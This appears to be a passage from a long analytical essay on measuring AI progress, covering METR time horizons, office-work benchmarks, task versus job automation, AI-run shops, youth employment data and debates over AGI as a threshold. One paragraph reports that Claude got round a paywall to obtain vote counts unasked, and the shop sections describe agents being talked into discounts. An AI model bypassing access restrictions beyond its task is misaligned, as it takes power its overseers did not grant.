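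The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Because METR averages only successful attempts, it can also underestimate the length of tasks that many people fail. Accounting for these failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The choice of statistical method matters more as models approach the limit of the test. METR (2026) reported in a March note that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

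The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that human time predicts difficulty well overall, but that the relationship bends between about two and 30 minutes. Doubling the length of tasks an AI can complete from four minutes to eight may therefore represent a different amount of progress than doubling it from four hours to eight.

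In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements with longer, more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

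### Reliability over many steps

Small risks of error add up over a long work task, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing 20 steps correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Longest task at 80% reliability | Longest task at 50% reliability |
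|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 13% | 11 steps | 34 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 22 steps | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 223 steps | 692 steps |

Halving an agent's per-step error rate doubles the length of task it can manage. Raising its success rate from 98% to 99% would be almost unnoticeable on a single step, but would appear as a doubling on METR's chart.

If errors occurred at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would always be about a third of the 50% horizon. Toby Ord explores this idea in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A constant error rate fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives that model's 50% horizon as about 55 minutes and its 80% horizon as about 20 minutes, compared with a predicted 18. For GPT-5, the predicted 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, well above the 25 that METR measured.

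Whether GPT-5 succeeded depended heavily on the task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help with only about a third of these tasks. An employer who knew which tasks it always got right could rely on it much more than its 80% horizon suggests.

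The simple arithmetic also assumes that agents never correct their mistakes. If the agent in the example caught and fixed half of its errors, its accuracy per step would rise from 98% to 99%, and its success over 20 steps from 67% to 82%. But according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, asking a model to reconsider can spoil correct answers. If the agent also spoiled 1% of its correct steps, its success over 20 steps would fall back to 67%.

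### Astra's results on office work

In OpenAI's own tables, Astra did much worse on messier office and professional work than on mathematics.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 83.0% | 73.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |

OpenAI lists AutomationBench under professional work and Agents' Last Exam under computer use. Astra had the best score on both, and more than doubled GPT-5.6's result on AutomationBench. But both scores are too low to suggest that Astra has mastered office work, and it scored a similar 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks.

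The tables don't include scores for people, so they can't show whether Astra is better or worse than a competent office worker. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench would be superhuman if professionals scored 35%, but far below human level if they scored 95%. The score also doesn't mean that Astra can do 41.4% of office work, because the tasks weren't chosen to reflect how often people do them.

### Why the tests disagree

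In autumn 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests used real professional work and had people judge the results.

Task length seems to explain only a small part of the gap between GPT-5's scores of 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The median task takes five hours in the published GDPval set and 11.5 hours in the Remote Labor Index. On METR's curve for GPT-5, the predicted success rates for tasks of those lengths are about 35% and 21%. The curve describes software tasks, however, and may not apply closely to other work.

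The two tests differ more in their deliverables. Many GDPval tasks call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index has far more video, 3D design and animation. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check such work. For example, agents commonly produced floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, which a person would notice by comparing the two.

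Graders' preferences also affect the scores. GDPval's graders choose the better deliverable, so a model can win because its report looks more professional. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly but often lost on formatting. A general prompt to check its files carefully raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style, and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its output. On the Remote Labor Index, an attractive deliverable still fails if a client would reject it.

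Clear instructions help models on all three tests. Graders rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. METR's main tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that software can check. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on software checks.

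All three tests also consist mainly of one-off assignments. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve working with a client or a team, and GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication or unwritten knowledge. An agent could do very well on either test without having to remember earlier conversations with colleagues.

The meaning of a result also depends on which people the model is compared with. GDPval compares a model with an experienced professional. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project, whom METR likens to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task in 30 minutes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do what that employee does in two hours.

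### Whether the tests flatter AI

Naam thinks tests like METR's greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compares METR-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. His figures put the horizon at 80% reliability at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. The METR-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

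*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

This is good evidence that real work is harder for AI than METR's tasks, though a factor of 33 may overstate the difference. The METR figure in the comparison is an extrapolation, and real work includes assignments that nobody could complete. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks would lower METR's figures much less, because people had completed most of its tasks.

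A smaller test of real work had a similar result with newer models. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The main reply is that AI systems taking these tests also lack help that a worker would have. Someone with an unclear assignment can ask a manager what it means, show a draft and correct it. GDPval allows none of this. The freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index could presumably ask their clients questions, but the agents could not. OpenAI says Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but it gets no credit for this on a test where nobody can answer.

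AI may also be most useful when working with a person, which tests of AI alone don't measure. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. A model that speeds up its user that much is valuable even if it would have failed the task alone.

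The reply is a persuasive defence of AI's usefulness but a less persuasive one of its autonomy, because help takes up somebody's time. On present evidence, the tests probably overstate AI's ability to work unsupervised more than they understate it. GPT-5 did worse when its instructions were less complete, and OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks. A fairer test would give an agent and a new employee the same vague assignment and the same colleague to consult, and deduct marks for the colleague's time. An agent would then lose marks for asking ten questions when the employee needed two, but not for failing to guess the answers.

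## The difference between automating tasks and replacing a job

Tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure how well AI systems do tasks, but employers hire people for jobs. An AI system could do most of a person's weekly tasks and still be unable to do that person's job. It could also put people out of work without being able to do anyone's whole job.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

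A task is one unit of work, such as reconciling a month's invoices. A job is the bundle of tasks, responsibilities and relationships that one person holds, such as accounts clerk at a particular building firm. An occupation is a category of similar jobs, such as bookkeeping.

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out the approach in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). In their model, a job is a collection of tasks, and as computers get cheaper, employers move some of those tasks from people to machines. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later described three effects on the demand for workers. Automation takes tasks away from people, but it also makes production cheaper, which can raise demand for the tasks people still do. Over time, new tasks also appear.

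Estimates of how many jobs are at risk depend heavily on whether researchers study occupations or individual jobs. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, put the figure at 9%.

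Both studies set the threshold for high risk at a 70% chance that machines could do the work, and Arntz and colleagues built on Frey and Osborne's estimates. But Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same risk. They had experts judge 70 occupations and used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which individual workers described what they did. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% risk, but only about a quarter of the clerks in the survey worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact.

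The 70% line exaggerates the disagreement. A later OECD study by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini (2018) also used data on individual workers and found 14% of jobs above the line and another 32% between 50% and 70%. Lowering the line to 50% would raise its total to 46%, close to Frey and Osborne's 47%. Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could do, not what employers would decide or how many new jobs would appear, although people often quote their figure as a forecast of job losses.

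### Why the weakest task matters

Adding up tasks assumes that each is worth something by itself, which often isn't true. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although almost everything else worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory after the seal in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). His model calculates the quality of a product by multiplying together the quality of every step. Ten steps at 90% quality give a product at 35%, and one worthless step makes the whole product worthless.

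*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to AI. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among several tasks. When a machine takes over one of them, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

As a simplified example, suppose a worker spends ten hours a week on each of a job's four tasks, and that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. Suppose also that a machine can do any of the tasks 80% as well as the worker does in ten hours.

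| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.00 |
| One | 13.3 | 1.90 |
| Two | 20 | 2.56 |
| Three | 40 | 2.05 |
| All four | None | 0.41 |

The machine is worse than the worker at every task, yet giving it two of the four tasks more than doubles the value of the result, while giving it all four cuts the value by more than half. The example assumes that spending twice as long on a task doubles its quality. Nobody writes a report twice as well by taking twice as long, but smaller gains would produce the same pattern.

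Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, because the tasks people still do become more valuable. They also criticise the exposure indices that many studies use to predict which jobs AI will affect. These indices rate each task in an occupation by whether AI could do it or speed it up, and average the ratings. If AI can do nine of an occupation's ten tasks, the occupation scores 90%, even if automating those nine makes the tenth more valuable. When tasks depend on each other like this, the indices overstate how many workers AI will displace.

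The O-ring argument is much stronger for a surgeon or a project manager, whose tasks all contribute to one result, than for a translator who handles twenty unrelated documents a week. One bad translation doesn't spoil the other nineteen, and an employer can hand the easy ones to a machine.

When tasks depend on each other, automation can also be delayed and then happen in large steps. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied AT&T, the American telephone company, where operators who connected calls by hand were once more than half the workforce. Inventors had built mechanical switches in the 1880s, but AT&T began automating only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Call switching was linked to nearly everything else the company did, so replacing the operators meant changing the rest of the business too.

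### How many workers are still needed

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each take a 40-hour week to produce one report. AI then automates 30 hours of the work on each report. A person still has to do the other 10 hours, so AI can't do anyone's whole job. But each worker can now produce four reports a week, so 25 workers can produce the original 100.

| Demand for reports | Workers needed |
|---|---|
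| Unchanged | 25 |
| Doubles | 50 |
| Rises fourfold | 100 |
| Rises fivefold | 125 |

Employment therefore falls unless demand rises at least fourfold. Demand is most likely to rise that much if reports become much cheaper and customers are very sensitive to price. If wages were the firm's only cost and AI were free, the price could fall by 75%. If wages were half the cost, the price could fall by only about 38%, and sales would still have to quadruple to save every job. The French Treasury paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes the same opposing forces and calls their net effect uncertain.

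The fourfold gain also assumes that nobody needs to check AI's work. If checking takes five hours per report, each report needs 15 hours of human time, and output per worker rises to only 2.7 times its original level. Gains accelerate as AI takes over the last remaining tasks. If AI did 35 hours of the work instead of 30, with no checking, each worker could produce eight reports instead of four. If it did 39 hours, each worker could produce 40.

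### What a list of tasks leaves out

Some of the work an employer pays for is hard to write down as a task. A list of an office manager's tasks might include ordering supplies and booking rooms, but it would probably leave out noticing that two departments are doing the same work. Someone has to decide what needs doing before a task can be given to a person or a machine.

Exceptions can also limit how much work AI saves. An insurer might receive 200 claims a week, of which AI can handle 190 (95%) correctly. If the AI reliably identifies the other ten, a person needs to read only those. Otherwise, a person may have to check all 200 to find them, so the AI would save much less than 95% of the work.

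A job also makes someone responsible for the result. An employer can dismiss a negligent accountant, a client can sue her, and a professional body can take away her licence. These penalties would have little effect on an AI system, so responsibility passes to a person or company that uses it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misled him about a discount. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that is liable for an AI system's mistakes has good reason to pay someone to catch them.

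Trust can keep a person in a job too. A patient may accept a diagnosis from software but want to discuss treatment with a doctor. This preference for a person may partly fade as people get used to AI, and some customers already prefer a machine to waiting on the phone. Trust and liability are obstacles to replacing people, but they don't show that AI can't do the work.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

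Demand for radiologists grew even though their work seemed ideal for automation. Scans are digital, and reading them largely involves recognising patterns. Companies built software to do this, and American regulators cleared hundreds of products. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

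Part of the explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a study in which they spent only 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI did all the reading instantly and perfectly, and the other work grew in line with the number of patients, each radiologist could handle about 56% more patients. An equal rise in demand would be enough to keep every radiologist employed.

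The software couldn't do all the reading, either. Many products detected only a single condition, and some performed worse at hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. Mousa also found that some malpractice insurers would not cover diagnoses that software made alone.

Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His forecast shows how easily someone can go from predicting that AI will be better at the main task to predicting that the job will disappear. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because nearly all the software hospitals used in those years was narrow. A system that could also talk to patients and advise surgeons would compete for work that takes up far more than 36% of a radiologist's time.

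### AI agents in charge of a shop

A more direct test of whether AI can do a job is to give it one. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. Anthropic described the results in *Project Vend* (2025).

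Claude was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, but the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and customers easily talked it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it only replied that it would keep the request in mind. These tasks weren't difficult. Claude would almost certainly have advised against selling a cube at a loss if someone had asked, but running the shop required it to consider this without being asked.

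Later that year Anthropic gave newer models better tools and made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop then mostly stopped losing money, which suggests some of the original failures were fairly easy to fix. Resisting manipulation was harder. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes a similar vending machine at The Wall Street Journal, where the agent in charge was soon manipulated.

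In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real store, Andon Market. Its founders signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and told Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make a profit. According to Fortune (2026), Luna hired two full-time workers. At a similarly run café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers.

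The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report, describes the shop's empty windows, enormous number of candles, and lack of price tags or an outside sign. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that the store lost $62,000 in its first four months. Luna had fallen behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily.

New shops often lose money, and no human manager ran an identical shop for comparison, so the loss alone doesn't show that Luna was worse than a person. The missing price tags and late rent are better evidence, because even an inexperienced manager would probably have dealt with them. Luna could do much of a manager's work, and the stronger models released since might do it better, but people would still have to take on the legal obligations. The founders signed the lease, and Fortune notes that Andon Labs, not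 Luna, formally employs the two workers.

### Why experts expect jobs to last longer than tasks

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The researchers forecast that machines could do every task by 2047 and that labour could be fully automated by 2116. Each date is the year by which they gave an even chance that unaided machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people.

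The two answers are hard to reconcile. If a job is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap also appeared in an earlier survey in the same series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which researchers thought the automation of all tasks was about 45 years away and the full automation of labour 122.

The survey's definition of full automation doesn't require anyone to use the machines, although Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as ability, which would explain a long delay. The definition included instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have overlooked these instructions.

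How the survey asked the questions probably matters too. Before giving a date for all labour, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" didn't bring to mind. Answers in these surveys are also sensitive to wording. People asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task said 17 years on average, while the answers of those asked for probabilities at fixed years implied 34.

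Respondents may also have pictured typical tasks when asked about tasks, and the hardest parts of a job when asked about jobs. Experts surveyed in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) similarly expected the last few tasks to take longer. They gave an even chance that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, but thought 99% would take 50 years.

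Automating the last few tasks greatly increases the number of jobs AI can do in full. If every job had 20 tasks and AI could do 90% of all tasks, with the rest spread randomly across jobs, it could do every task in only 12% of jobs. At 99%, it could do every task in 82% of them. Hard tasks cluster in certain jobs, so the true shares would be higher, but a few hard tasks can still keep many jobs from being fully automated.

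The survey is better evidence of how researchers think than of when AI will reach particular capabilities. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, three years after the survey. When respondents named occupations that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named computer and mathematical work, where AI has since made some of its fastest progress.

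### Employment since ChatGPT

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known American evidence on AI and employment. It used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

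Young workers did much worse. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the first group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the second (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in less exposed work, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

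Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the employment gap for young workers without claiming to estimate AI's effect on it. AI may be a cause because the declines are concentrated where people use it to automate tasks instead of to help with them, and because the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or account for remote work. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they suggest that AI is better at the written knowledge people learn in college than at what they pick up through experience.

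The case against is that the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, is smaller in national surveys, and partly reflects trends that began before ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis in an earlier version of the study flawed. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on November 30 that year, so it can hardly explain effects that began much earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed young workers had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position by then, so the later decline wasn't just a correction.

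French employers have also hired fewer young people. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people were also leaving their jobs, which left firms with fewer places to fill and could explain some of the fall in hiring. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively was not significantly different from employment elsewhere.

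According to the headline of Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), AI is replacing remote workers first. The summary of the Banque de France's *Generative AI* describes changes in hiring and departures but doesn't report that pattern. A firm that hires one graduate instead of two may have automated some of the second graduate's tasks, or it may just expect lower sales.

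Canadian data give less support to an AI explanation. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment had generally grown regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The researchers couldn't separate any effect of AI from the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes and trade tensions with the United States. A newer Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which makes a general slowdown a more likely cause of that decline. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, but it dates the start of this growing risk to 2019, well before ChatGPT.

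All these studies classify occupations by their tasks, so they can't show whether AI replaced a particular worker. They also can't detect some harms, such as a graduate having to take a worse job in a less exposed occupation. On present evidence, AI may well have reduced hiring for some junior jobs, particularly in the US, but it hasn't caused a large fall in total employment.

### The case that whole jobs will go

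People who expect AI to replace whole jobs can accept nearly all of this evidence. They argue that AI is also getting better at the tasks that protect jobs today, and that it will eventually be able to do things like remember to pay the rent. In the example of the 40-hour report, a firm would still need 25 of its 100 workers if AI did 30 of the hours, but fewer than three if it did 39, unless demand grew. Employment could look stable for years and then fall quickly as AI took over the last few hours.

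In the O-ring model, automation could also hurt workers. If a project has 20 steps and AI gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the whole project succeeds 98% of the time. If a person who is right 95% of the time does one of the steps, success falls to 93%. Because she is now less reliable than the AI, the employer has a reason to remove her even if she works for free. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, so the change could be sudden even when the technology improves smoothly.

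A new company can also organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from an older one. The older company's staff can then lose their jobs even though no machine has learned to do them. Law and custom can slow this down, but they can change. Driverless taxis already carry passengers because the companies that run them accept responsibility for the driving and regulators allow it.

When machines took over farm work, people moved into factories and offices, where they could do things that machines couldn't. That history is less reassuring about AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that AI is different because it is becoming a substitute for human labour in general, not for particular jobs. If a system matched the full range of human mental abilities, it could do most new office jobs as soon as they appeared. Today's systems haven't shown that they can do this, as the shops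 suggest, so the argument is much stronger as a forecast about AGI than as a description of AI in 2026.

Economists often argue that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything, because computing power is limited and companies would use it where it was most valuable. Similarly, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing the secretary, since an hour of her legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. The economists are right, but the work might not pay a decent wage. If $1 of computing could do everything the secretary does in an hour, few employers would pay much more than $1 for that hour.

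## Whether AGI is a useful threshold

People mostly care about AGI because of what they expect to follow it, such as mass unemployment, much faster economic growth or a loss of human control. If none of these begins when a system reaches the AGI threshold, it matters much less where that threshold is set.

### The case that AGI is not a milestone

In May 2025 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that nothing in particular will happen when a company builds AGI. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and slow to have effects, unlike the atomic bomb, which was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because everyone could tell whether it had exploded and it changed the world almost at once.

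In their view, every way of defining AGI has a serious weakness. OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people at work, which depends on the world as well as the system. An AI can't outperform a medical researcher, for example, unless people let it run trials on patients, so no laboratory test could show whether a system meets the definition. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are difficult to check. Those based on its behaviour usually rely on benchmarks, and developers can raise benchmark scores without making a system more useful.

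They argue that the effects will be slow, as they were with electricity, because companies have to build products around AI, train staff and reorganise, and governments have to change laws. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it was extraordinary because it continued for so long. At 2% a year, an economy grows about sevenfold in a century, though no single year looks like a turning point.

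The employment figures since ChatGPT are consistent with this view, but the argument works only for effects that need many people to adopt AI. A company that uses its own AI to speed up its research doesn't have to wait for others to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They doubt AI will rapidly improve itself, but they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems in case it does. They point out that definitions of AGI don't provide such a warning, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI.

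Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that people won't inevitably lose control once AI reaches some level of capability. They distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is how much it can change its surroundings. A system's power depends on what people allow it to do. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes both capability and power, since proving theorems is a capability and ordering laboratory materials is a power.

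This distinction is useful but less clear than it sounds. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a related report in which Anthropic says that Claude got round a paywall to obtain vote counts in Georgia during an internal project, although nobody had asked it to. A system that can get round restrictions has more power than its designers intended.

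### Whether AGI should be a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a research goal rather than as a milestone. They think the term makes researchers appear to agree on a goal when they don't, makes badly designed experiments easier to defend, and makes political choices look technical. They also think money and luck have too much influence over which goals researchers adopt, and that the pursuit of AGI excludes other disciplines and the people AI affects.

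Their most practical complaint is about "generality debt", their term for using a system's flexibility as an excuse to postpone decisions about what it is for. An engineer can test a bridge for 40-tonne lorries because somebody has decided what will cross it. A developer who advertises a system for any task in any environment hasn't specified its normal operating conditions, so nobody can test whether it works under them.

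They recommend pursuing many specific goals instead. They recognise that specific goals have problems too, and fear that the ARC puzzles, for example, encourage researchers to chase high scores. If the field must have one overall goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is at least as vague as AGI, though they argue that researchers already have good methods for checking whether a technology meets people's needs.

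One reply to these objections is that a shared goal helps to organise research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider a version of this argument that relies on better definitions, such as the Levels of AGI, and concede that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids their objections. The ARC tests offer some support for the argument. Chollet's idea of general intelligence gave hundreds of researchers a common problem, and each time AI systems caught up, it guided the choice of what to test next. The specific puzzles made progress measurable, but the broader goal explained why that progress mattered.

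### Generality depends on the choice of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is AGI" is an incomplete statement, like "this town is 40 miles away". He writes the complete version as:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the system, T is the set of possible tasks, and μ gives the share of each kind of task. Π measures performance, and B is the budget of computing, time and other resources. Changing T, μ, Π or B can change whether the same system counts as AGI.

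Whether a system meets a performance standard can depend on the mix of tasks it is given. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of contract-drafting tasks and 40% of video-editing tasks, and the standard is 80% overall. It would pass with a success rate of 89.5% at a law firm where 90% of the tasks are drafting and 10% are editing, but fail with a rate of 45.5% at a studio where those proportions are reversed.

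Majumdar's proof uses a more extreme version of this example. He takes a system that does better on one task than another, and imagines one world that contains only the first task and another that contains only the second. If the standard is set between the two scores, the system meets it in the first world but not in the second. He also shows that if a system had to meet the standard under every possible mix of tasks, its overall score would be its score on its worst task.

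The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the choice of tasks is arbitrary. No serious definition of AGI refers to a world with only one task. If a system beat people at nearly everything, every reasonable mix of tasks would give the same answer. By the same reasoning as the proof, no one would be a good driver in any absolute sense, since some drivers are excellent in cities and terrible on ice.

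He also claims that a system can lose its AGI status after an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks, but his theorem doesn't quite support this, because it requires a shift larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a definition allows 5% failures and a system currently has none, the new mix would have to give more than 5% of its weight to tasks the system can't do. Only a system already close to the limit can lose its AGI status after a tiny change.

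### Why people still want a line

Vague terms can mark real differences. "Bald" has no exact cutoff, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, ELIZA is clearly not AGI, and a system that could do every human job clearly would be. But a vague term is least useful for borderline cases, and the leading models of 2026 are borderline under several definitions.

Laws need thresholds even where nothing changes abruptly. People's judgment doesn't suddenly improve when they turn eighteen, but a fixed voting age is still better than judging each voter's maturity. A legal threshold should be easy to check, though, and it is hard to check whether a system is AGI. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, instead presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a company can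 estimate it before training begins.

It also matters who decides whether AGI has been reached. Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare that they have built AGI, since their valuations may partly depend on having promised it. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, the promise of imminent AGI already influences debates about how AI affects society. Under OpenAI's former agreement with Microsoft, declaring AGI could also have contractual value. A narrower threshold would reduce these problems only if someone other than the company could check whether it had been met.

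### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI's effect on AI research, which is much closer to the early warning system that Kapoor and Narayanan wanted. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a developer can meet this threshold in two ways.

One threshold is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said in November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem close to this. The other is AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. This second threshold also requires that AI research assistance plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and that further acceleration seems likely.

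Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. If programmers set up their experiments in half the time but wait just as long for computers to run them, the models won't improve twice as fast.

The policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. On 9 November, the company said that Mythos 5.2 itself probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it stated in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements are compatible because the first was only about Mythos 5.2, while the second took into account the progress Anthropic expects.

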